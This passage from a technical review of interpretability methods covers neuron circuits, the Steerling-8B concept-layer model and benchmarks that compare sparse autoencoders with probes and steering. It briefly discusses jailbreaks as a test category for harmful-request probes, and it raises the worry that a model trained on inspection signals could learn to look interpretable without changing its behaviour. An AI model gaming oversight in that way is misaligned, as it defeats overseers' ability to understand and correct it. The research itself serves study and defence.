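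SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by improving the estimate of each neuron's effect. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they treat the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed when calculating the slopes, but they test the resulting circuits on the original model. With this change, neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits made from publicly released SAEs. Neuron circuits also require no dictionary and have no error terms.

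Researchers repeated the Dallas example with 257 influential neurons, then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the groups in Haiku. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's answer for five of the six. Across 50 similar questions, one neuron described as responding to "is" in text about state capitals could switch most answers from the capital to the state.

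The neurons are not always as specific as their group labels. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one that promotes "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". The team also needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to reach a faithfulness above 80% on subject–verb agreement. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

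Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but they selected neurons by how active they were and, as Arora and colleagues point out, never tried selecting them by their effect on the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski provide further evidence for neurons. When they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, in some versions adding small learned corrections, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders.

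These results weaken the case for SAEs more than the case for post-hoc interpretability. If useful circuits can be traced through an ordinary model's neurons, researchers may not need a new architecture or a dictionary to find them. A dictionary can still help by providing more specific units and shorter paths.

Sparse weight decomposition, which replaces a weight matrix with two sparse ones, also avoids training a dictionary. For one GPT-2 matrix, Yan and colleagues needed a few thousand tokens to reach a low replacement error, compared with about a million for a transcoder. Another version uses no text at all, so researchers could in principle apply it throughout training to see how circuits form. This version stayed closer to the original weights than the one that uses text, but it preserved the model's predictions less well when very sparse.

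The method also works on attention matrices, which MLP transcoders do not decompose. In one GPT-2 head, removing one unit from the decomposed query matrix moved much of the attention to the first token and changed one attention weight by 0.78. The team also inspected six influential units in a circuit that compares numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They labelled the units using only 2,048 tokens of text, so this is weak evidence that the units have consistent meanings.

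### Reading a latent's role from its weights

A circuit is only as readable as the descriptions of its nodes, which are usually based on text that activates a latent. Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled latents this way even in arithmetic. They thought one latent represented sums ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use the weights instead. To find which tokens a latent promotes, they multiply its output direction by the vectors the model uses to score next tokens. A latent passes their test if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and if it promotes a few tokens much more than the rest. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about a quarter of latents passed. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the first layers and over half did in the last. These fractions depend on thresholds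 they chose by inspection, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the thresholds.

They then removed individual latents and measured how much the score of each latent's top token changed. In 88–100% of cases, latents that passed had a larger effect than comparable latents that failed. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for latents that passed, depending on the layer, and at most 0.13 for those that failed.

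A latent that fails the test may still affect attention in the next layer. To check this, Liu and Deng also multiply the latent's output direction by that layer's query and key matrices, which shows whether it affects which tokens a token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to that token. These effects were greatest in the middle layers. A description of the text that activates a latent can miss this role.

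### What remains in the error terms

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of latents. The completeness score is the share of input to the nodes that does not come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the stricter replacement score as the share of influence from the prompt to the output that never passes through an error node.

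The unexplained share of influence grows with the length of a path. If 80% of every node's input comes from latents or tokens, error-free paths account for $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the influence over two steps and $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ over four. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders had a similar completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

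Improvements since then have been gradual. The transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* sets one limit on the number of active latents across all layers, instead of a fixed limit for each layer. With 360 active latents per token, this raised the average replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008.

The method fails completely on some prompts, which an average can hide. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognized the request as harmful. Transcoders are most likely to fail on unusual text like this because it differs from the text used in training.

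Training a transcoder takes relatively little compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip, and one with 5 million latents for the 9B model about 3,800 hours. The production model also keeps its full capability, without the much greater compute that weight-sparse training requires.

The graphs give researchers testable explanations of some of the model's answers. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one successful case, they found that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before starting a line of verse. They found latents for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, they could not tell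 whether the model had failed to plan or the transcoder had missed the word.

The same ambiguity affects safety checks. A graph that shows a harmful step gives investigators something to test in the model, but Lindsey and colleagues say finding no such step would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. Neuron circuits have no error terms, but researchers still have to leave out much of what they find, as Arora and colleagues did when they reduced 257 neurons to 23.

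## Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in concept layer

Researchers have to work out what a latent or neuron means after the model is trained. For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs instead chose more than 33,000 concepts before training. The model has 8 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Monet model. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026 and later described it in a technical report. All the test results come from the company itself.

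The design is a version of the concept bottleneck, in which a model first predicts a set of named concepts and then bases its answer on them. For example, a bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape, then add up their contributions to each species' score. Koh and others introduced the idea for classification in 2020. Ismail and others (2024) extended it to generative models and added unlabelled concepts to capture what the named ones miss. According to Madsen and colleagues, both worked on a much smaller scale than Steerling-8B, with far fewer concepts. Sun and others (2025) built concept-bottleneck language models with concepts for narrow tasks such as sorting news stories by subject.

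### A layer of concepts before the output

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens. The concept layer doesn't depend on diffusion, and the team also added it to next-token models.

Before its output layer computes the logits $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$, Steerling-8B splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

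$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j.$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, comes from 33,732 labelled concepts. Each has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$. The second part, $\hat{u}$, has the same form and comes from 101,196 unlabelled concepts. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains of $h$. The logit splits in the same way:

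$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

If the concept "Tenant-landlord legal relations" has an activation of 0.8 and its vector has a dot product of 2.5 with the stored vector for "lease", the concept adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the logit for "lease". In the final model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to a token.

Because the residual is defined by subtraction, the three parts add up to $h$ whatever the concepts are. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) includes a diagram of the model from outside Guide Labs that shows the same two steps, removing the concept information to get the residual and then adding it back. Replacing every concept vector with a random one would leave the unedited model's output unchanged. In this respect, the layer is like an SAE with its error term restored, so any advantage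 has to come from how Guide Labs trained the model.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version that had no residual, so everything the output layer received had to come from a concept. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and kept the residual. Without it, the validation loss was much worse, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, was about 0.31 instead of 0.36 (guessing gives 0.25).

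### Where the labels come from

The team found no existing list of concepts broad enough for a language model's training text, so they built one with an automated pipeline called Atlas. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model tag each chunk, which produced 14 million distinct tags. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model then named the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts, such as "Infant feeding nutrition" and "Blockchain-based digital assets". The rest of the list is about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for subjects relevant to AI alignment.

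A smaller model then labelled the full training corpus, about 1.5 trillion tokens. To check these labels, the team had a language model rate them on chunks held out from the labeller's training. The average rating was 2.94, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present", so Steerling-8B learned from fairly noisy labels.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people recognize the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed words that are unusually common in the chunks labeled with that concept. Nine annotators, who did not see the label, tried to name what the words had in common. The annotators found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent.

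Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. On a scale of 1 to 5, the Atlas names averaged 3.98 and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team chose them.

This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled text. But the annotators never saw when a concept in Steerling-8B was active, so the study doesn't show that the model's own concepts match their names. The evidence for that comes from automated tests. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model detects labelled concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, so a passage with a given label scores higher than one without it about 96% of the time. In another test, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that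 its vector promotes most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

### What the training losses ask for

The main loss rewards correct predictions, as in any language model. A concept loss rewards agreement with the labels. Because the labels say only that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk, the model combines its activations for concept $i$ over all the tokens $t$:

$$k_i^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}\,(1 - k_{i,t}).$$

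Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three tokens give $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.928$, so a high activation on one token is enough to make the result high.

Two further losses train only the unlabelled concepts. One is the squared error between $\hat{u}$ and the part of $h$ that the correct labels leave unexplained. The other penalizes correlation between $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{k}$. During pretraining, the unlabelled concepts are therefore trained much like an SAE, by reconstructing an activation, but with no penalty on how many are active.

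During training, the team also randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model can't depend on it too heavily. They start by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels, then do so less and less often.

Each concept has its own vector, which makes the concepts easy to list. Madsen and colleagues write that, because the vectors are separate, the design "sidesteps superposition by construction." But nearly 135,000 vectors can't all be perpendicular in a 4,096-dimensional space, so they still interfere with one another. To save memory, the team also confined the unlabelled vectors to a 256-dimensional subspace, with about 395 vectors for each dimension.

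### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training makes a given type of explanation meet five conditions. *Nativeness* means that the units in the explanation take part in computing the output. *Agreement* means that the explanation predicts the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. If $\Delta\ell_y$ is the actual change in a logit and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}_y$ the predicted one, the condition is

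$$\left|\Delta\ell_y - \widehat{\Delta\ell}_y\right| \leq \xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$. *Validity* means that training has prepared the model for the edited states. *Interpretation* means that the descriptions of the units are accurate, and *coverage* that the units account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

They argue that SAEs fail on agreement because "reconstruction geometry does not imply causal role". As evidence, they cite the study in which SAEs with partly random weights scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

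That is a fair criticism of many SAEs, but it doesn't separate Steerling-8B's concept layer from an SAE in the same place. Suppose someone trains an SAE on the vector $h$ that an ordinary model's output layer reads, after the final normalization. With activations $z_i$, latent directions $d_i$, a bias $b$ and an error term $e$,

$$h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e, \qquad \ell_y = b^\top W_y + \sum_i z_i\,d_i^\top W_y + e^\top W_y.$$

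This is as exact as the equation for Steerling-8B. As an example, let $h = (3, 1)$ and $W_y = (2, -1)$, so the logit is 5:

| Part of $h$ | Vector | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 |
| Latent 1, with activation 2 | (2, 0) | 4.0 |
| Latent 2, with activation 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| Error term | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 5.0 |

According to the table, switching off latent 1 should lower the logit by 4. If we leave the bias and error term in place, $h$ becomes $(1, 1)$ and the logit falls to 1, so the prediction is exact and the SAE meets the agreement condition with $\xi = 0$. A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* makes a similar comparison, describing the model as a diffusion model with an SAE before its output layer.

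Normalization matters if the SAE reads the vector before it is normalized. RMSNorm, a common type, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, $s$. (It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which can be absorbed into $W_y$.) The contributions still add up after division by $s$, but an edit also changes $s$. With the same numbers, $s$ is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the logit is 2.24. The drop predicted from the table is $4 / 2.24 \approx 1.79$, but the edited vector has $s = 1$ and a logit of 1, so the actual drop is 1.24. Training the SAE on the normalized vector avoids this problem. Steerling-8B's published equations also avoid it, because they put nothing between the concept layer and the output layer.

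Agreement is easy to achieve at this point in a model because the last step is linear. Random directions would also pass if the error term stays fixed. The criticism is stronger for an SAE in a middle layer, where later layers can respond to an edit in complicated ways.

Steerling-8B differs from an ordinary model with an SAE mainly in the error, the labels and the training. Dropping parts of the residual during training pushes Steerling-8B to put more of its prediction into concepts, while an ordinary model's training does nothing to make it suit an SAE. The labelled concepts also keep the same names in every training run, whereas two SAEs can learn different latents from the same model. However, an SAE has the advantage of being able to find features nobody thought to list.

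Steerling-8B has a further advantage on validity. Researchers often measure how much a word in the prompt matters by comparing the output with the word in place and with it blanked out, but most models have never been trained to treat a blank as missing information. Steerling-8B was, because its training used masked tokens. This advantage comes from diffusion training rather than the concept layer.

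### How much of the prediction the concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage as

$$\frac{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y|}{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y| + |\varepsilon^\top W_y|},$$

averaged over many predictions. Steerling-8B scored 0.876, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. This doesn't mean that named concepts explain 87.6% of the prediction, because the score combines labelled and unlabelled concepts. If the labelled ones contribute 0.5 to a logit, the unlabelled ones 8 and the residual 1.2, the score is 0.876. It would be the same with the first two numbers swapped. Guide Labs has not published the split, so the share that runs through named concepts is unknown.

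Because the score uses absolute values, it can also be high when the concepts' contributions cancel out. If the labelled concepts contribute 10, the unlabelled ones −10 and the residual 2, the score is 0.91, even though the concepts add nothing to the logit of 2 overall. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is some evidence that such cases are not typical. Removing the labelled and unlabelled concepts separately would show how much the model depends on each.

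Someone has to work out what the unlabelled concepts mean, which is also a weakness of SAE latents. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents 50 of these concepts and argues that post-hoc methods face an "irreducible ambiguity" because activations can be divided up in infinitely many ways. But the argument applies to the unlabelled concepts too, because reconstruction also determines most of what they learn.

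A coverage score also needs a baseline, such as the score for an SAE on the last layer of an ordinary model of the same size. The same formula can be applied to the SAE's latents and error term. Guide Labs doesn't report this comparison.

### Capability and scale

Guide Labs trained next-token and diffusion models of various sizes, with and without the concept layer, on training budgets spanning three orders of magnitude. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer has a small, fixed effect on how performance scales, rather than a penalty that grows with model size. Adding the layer changed the exponent that relates loss to compute from −0.060 to −0.070 in next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models.

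The steeper slope comes partly from the smallest models, which have to use the same list of concepts as the largest, so it favours the concept layer less than it seems to. The layer makes up 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. It would make up less than 1% of a frontier model if the list stayed the same length, but larger models might need a longer list, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts.

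Guide Labs predicted from the smaller models that Steerling-8B would have a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The forecast was fairly good, given that Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest runs used to make it. We can't tell from this how much the concept layer hurt performance, because Guide Labs reports no 8-billion-parameter model without one.

The benchmarks don't isolate that loss in performance either. The table shows scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), along with the average of seven tests. The scores for the other models come from their developers' reports.

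| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The other six models used 2 to 16 times as much compute and average 57.8, which puts Steerling-8B about 11% below their average. It beats the two weakest models but is almost 16 points behind the best. The models differ in their training data, and at least some of Steerling-8B's shortfall has nothing to do with interpretability. For example, its MMLU score fell in the second half of pretraining because the team masked too much of the text. The results show that a model with a concept layer can be reasonably capable at this size, but none of the models in the table is close to the frontier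 in 2026.

Guide Labs also reports that interpretability improves with scale. As compute increased, the models detected labelled concepts more accurately, separated labelled from unlabelled concepts more cleanly, relied less on the residual, and learned concept vectors that better matched the concepts' names. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models were better at detecting and separating concepts, while more training text improved the match with the names.

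The trends are encouraging for the concept layer, but all four measures describe only that layer, and three of them closely follow something the training rewards. No loss in these runs directly targeted the fourth, the match between vectors and names. Coverage in Steerling-8B was 0.876, lower than the 0.919 expected from the smaller models.

### Editing the concepts

If the model uses its concepts, adding a concept to its computation should change what it writes. Madsen and colleagues tested this by adding a concept's vector in the layers below the concept layer. After the main pretraining run, about a third of the concepts stayed inactive no matter how strongly the team added them. Pretraining had not included such edits, so the model had not learned to respond to them.

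The team then trained it to do so in four short phases, adding a concept's vector and rewarding the model for activating the concept and for favouring words associated with it. For each of 72 concepts, a language model rated from 0 to 2 how strongly the text expressed the concept and, separately, how well the text read.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, before edit training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
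| Adding the vector, before edit training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Adding the vector, after edit training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Adding the vector expressed the concept more strongly than naming and describing it in the prompt, but the text read much worse. Even after the extra training, adding the vector had a slightly lower combined score than prompting had before the training. Guide Labs doesn't report prompting results for the later model. In an earlier test on 100 concepts, it raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783, while quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Neither test included an SAE.

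### Hidden information in named concepts

A concept can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem known as concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The unit's contribution to each logit would still be exact, but anyone who read the label would misunderstand what that contribution meant.

The concept loss does little to prevent this. Suppose that "sports" has an activation of 0.9 on ten tokens when an athlete is a man and 0.6 when the athlete is a woman. The combined values for the chunks are

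$$1 - 0.1^{10} \approx 1.0000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.4^{10} \approx 0.9999,$$

so the loss hardly distinguishes them. The concept's contribution to the logit for "he" is nevertheless 50% larger in the first case. The penalty on correlation wouldn't catch this either, because it compares labelled concepts with unlabelled ones and doesn't look for extra information within a single concept.

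Guide Labs' main safeguard is to replace predicted concepts with the correct labels during training, so that the output layer can't learn to rely on hidden variations in the activations. This also helps keep concept vectors tied to their names. In a smaller model, phasing out the correct labels completely during pretraining left benchmark results unchanged, but the match between vectors and names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5. It reached about 3.7 when correct labels were used half the time.

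The team did phase out the use of correct labels in the last 150 billion tokens of Steerling-8B's training, since the model won't have them when people run it. The match stayed at 3.77, which is reassuring about the vectors. But this score doesn't depend on the activations, so it wouldn't detect the hidden information in the "sports" example. Researchers could test for such leakage by checking whether the activation of "sports" predicts gender among passages that are equally about sports.

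### Training for the appearance of interpretability

The forum post raises the concern that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Researchers often warn against training on the signals people use to inspect a model, because the model may learn to pass the inspection without changing its underlying behaviour.

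The simplest version of this objection fails because a concept's contribution is part of the logit, so changing that contribution alone does change the output. But the concept can still explain little about the unedited model. The residual makes up any difference between $h$ and the concepts, so if a labelled concept adds 3 to a logit, the residual can subtract 3. The list of contributions would then include a concept that had no net effect on the model's decision.

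Guide Labs can argue that such cancellation is limited, because removing the residual has little effect. It can also cite the score for how well vectors match their names, which had already reached 3.73 before the team trained the model to respond to edits, even though no loss directly rewarded this match during pretraining. The slight rise to 3.77 after the later training is weaker evidence, because that training rewarded concepts for promoting associated words.

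### The layers below

The concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers, and its readings don't show how those layers computed $h$. Madsen and colleagues accept this, promising particular kinds of explanation without claiming that the entire model is understandable. For example, if the model were asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the layer might show that concepts for Texas and for state capitals favoured "Austin". It wouldn't show whether the model had first identified the state or had memorized the answer, which an attribution graph might reveal. Most of the labels also describe the subject of a text rather than steps in reasoning.

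The failed edits suggest that a concept's vector does not automatically represent that concept in the lower layers. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) found a similar problem in ordinary language models. A single vector could steer a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. Two vectors that each worked for one task could produce an unrelated one when added together. These findings don't affect the sum at Steerling-8B's output, which is linear by design, but they give reason to doubt that directions keep a fixed meaning throughout the layers below. To trace the computation there, researchers would still need transcoders, neuron circuits or a design that also constrains those layers.

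## Detecting, steering and auditing with sparse autoencoder features

An SAE gives an ordinary model something like Steerling-8B's list of concepts, but after training and without labels. If its latents are the variables the model works with, they should help people detect what the model represents and change what it does. These tasks have right answers, and researchers can compare SAEs with simpler methods on them. Several groups did so in 2025, and the SAEs usually did worse.

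### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 sets of yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained classifiers to answer these questions from Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token. A standard linear probe learns a weight for every number in the activation. The SAE probe first picks the latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and learns weights only for those.

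The team expected this restriction to help when the training data were poor. A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in a small dataset, while a probe that uses only a few latents for real concepts should be less prone to this.

To imitate a practitioner's choice, the researchers used validation data to pick the best of five standard methods for each dataset, then measured that method on separate test data. They repeated this with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test result got slightly worse. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain with very few training examples or very unequal classes. SAE probes also did not beat logistic regression when the researchers flipped some of the training labels.

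A well-described latent can be narrower than the concept it seems to represent. In one case, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in texts with an AUC of 0.99, where chance is 0.5. When the team translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The latent responds mainly to the English words, unlike Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent, which worked across languages.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the standard probes still saw only the last token. The team therefore added a probe that weighs all the tokens:

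$$\sum_t \text{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v).$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $q$ learns which tokens matter, and $v$ learns what to read from them. The SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a recurring pattern in which the researchers wanted SAEs to win, but early gains disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

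In one case, an SAE latent handled faulty labels better than logistic regression did. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In a sample of these sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. The SAE had learned this latent without the labels, so their errors were less likely to affect it. However, logistic regression could also help find mislabelled sentences.

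### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

By 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had released a large public collection of SAEs and had a considerable stake in the method. That year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the team had tested SAEs on a safety problem, recognizing harmful user requests.

Probes were trained on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested on 3,850 prompts from other collections. The test set included new jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get around a model's refusal to help. It also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

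A linear probe was almost perfect on these unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. No single SAE latent could fit the training data well. About 20 latents together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of this gap.

The error term, which is the part of the activation missing from the SAE's reconstruction, explains some of the shortfall. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activation had an AUC 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

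After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though they did not call SAEs useless. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls the wider loss of interest an overcorrection, arguing that many latents are interpretable and that researchers have only begun to explore ways of training SAEs.

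A linear probe also has an advantage in these tests, because all its weights are fitted to labelled examples. It may combine dozens of features that the model keeps separate. Its success shows that the activations contain information about harmful intent, but the model may have no single variable for that intent. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, and Kantamneni and colleagues concede that a model's true features might help only slightly.

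Probing is also a poor test of whether latents are real, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random output directions do almost as well at it as trained SAEs. I therefore take these results as good evidence against using SAEs to detect concepts for which labelled examples exist, but as weaker evidence that SAEs miss the model's own features.

### Steering in AxBench

Steering is a more direct test of whether a direction affects behaviour, because researchers change the activations and see what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Its concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

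For detection, a language model wrote texts with and without each concept. The tests included near misses, which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the edited model answered ordinary instructions, and a judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent text ($f$). The overall score is

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

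Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero.

One of the simplest alternatives to an SAE is the difference in means. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and steers by adding a multiple of the result:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha w.$$

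The table shows averages over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, uses labelled examples to learn one direction for both tasks.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent that supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
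| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The latents that supplied the concepts scored low on detection, which suggests that many of the published descriptions were poor. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions, which often mention particular tokens and miss more abstract patterns. When they used labelled examples to choose a latent instead, detection rose to 0.917, about the same as the score of a classifier that only counts words, but steering did not improve.

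The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. A direction that detects a concept well may have little effect when used for steering, so SAEs are not the only method that steers poorly. But ReFT-r1 steered much better than these SAE latents, using a single direction in an ordinary model.

### Better labels for the same latents

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench understated how well SAEs perform. They matched latents with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each latent, they measured the fraction of a post's tokens on which it was active, and treated a high fraction as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They scored these predictions with a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is.

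They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little estimated effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA averaged 0.59 on this model and SAEs averaged 0.17. Prompting was still better overall, although its lead mostly disappeared on the rating for including the concept.

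The gain seems to come mainly from choosing better latents and labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their original descriptions, they got results close to AxBench's. The latents they selected steered better than random ones, even with the original descriptions. Their SAEs were also much sparser, with about ten active latents per token, but denser ones worked about as well. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference.

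Jørgensen and Hansen also say they depart from AxBench by setting the steering strength separately for each latent. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength for each concept too, so this probably explains little of the gain.

The selection also makes the test easier. AxBench sampled from the whole list of described latents, while the new method searches for pairs of latents and tags that match well. The results show that some latents steer well, but someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find no good latent for it. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new, simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. The new method did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

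Even successful steering can be crude. When a latent for alcohol was turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned the user about excessive drinking. The answer scored 1.5 out of 2. When a latent for China was turned up, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it ignored the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in deployed products.

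### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend SAEs on different grounds, arguing that they can propose concepts nobody thought to look for. In probing and steering tests, by contrast, someone names the concept in advance, so a simple method can learn it from examples or a prompt.

One application is finding what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, find latents that predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods of finding topics in text, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful.

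Imperfect latents do less harm in generating hypotheses than in detection. If a latent for surprise misses some surprising headlines, it is a less accurate detector, but researchers can still label all the headlines for surprise and check whether surprise predicts clicks.

Smith and colleagues benefited from this while preparing their data. One latent that separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realized only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this before training any of the final probes, so the SAE probably improved the linear probe that outperformed it. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They could also find this flaw without an SAE, by running a linear probe on a large collection of ordinary text and looking at where it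 responded most.

Peng and colleagues' contrast with concept bottleneck models applies to Steerling-8B's labelled concepts, but not to designs such as MoE-X or weight-sparse transformers, whose neurons also acquire their meanings during training. Some of the successes are also more about text than about models. For example, we can learn something about headlines from a latent that predicts clicks, whether or not a language model uses that latent in its computation.

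### Searching for hidden behaviour

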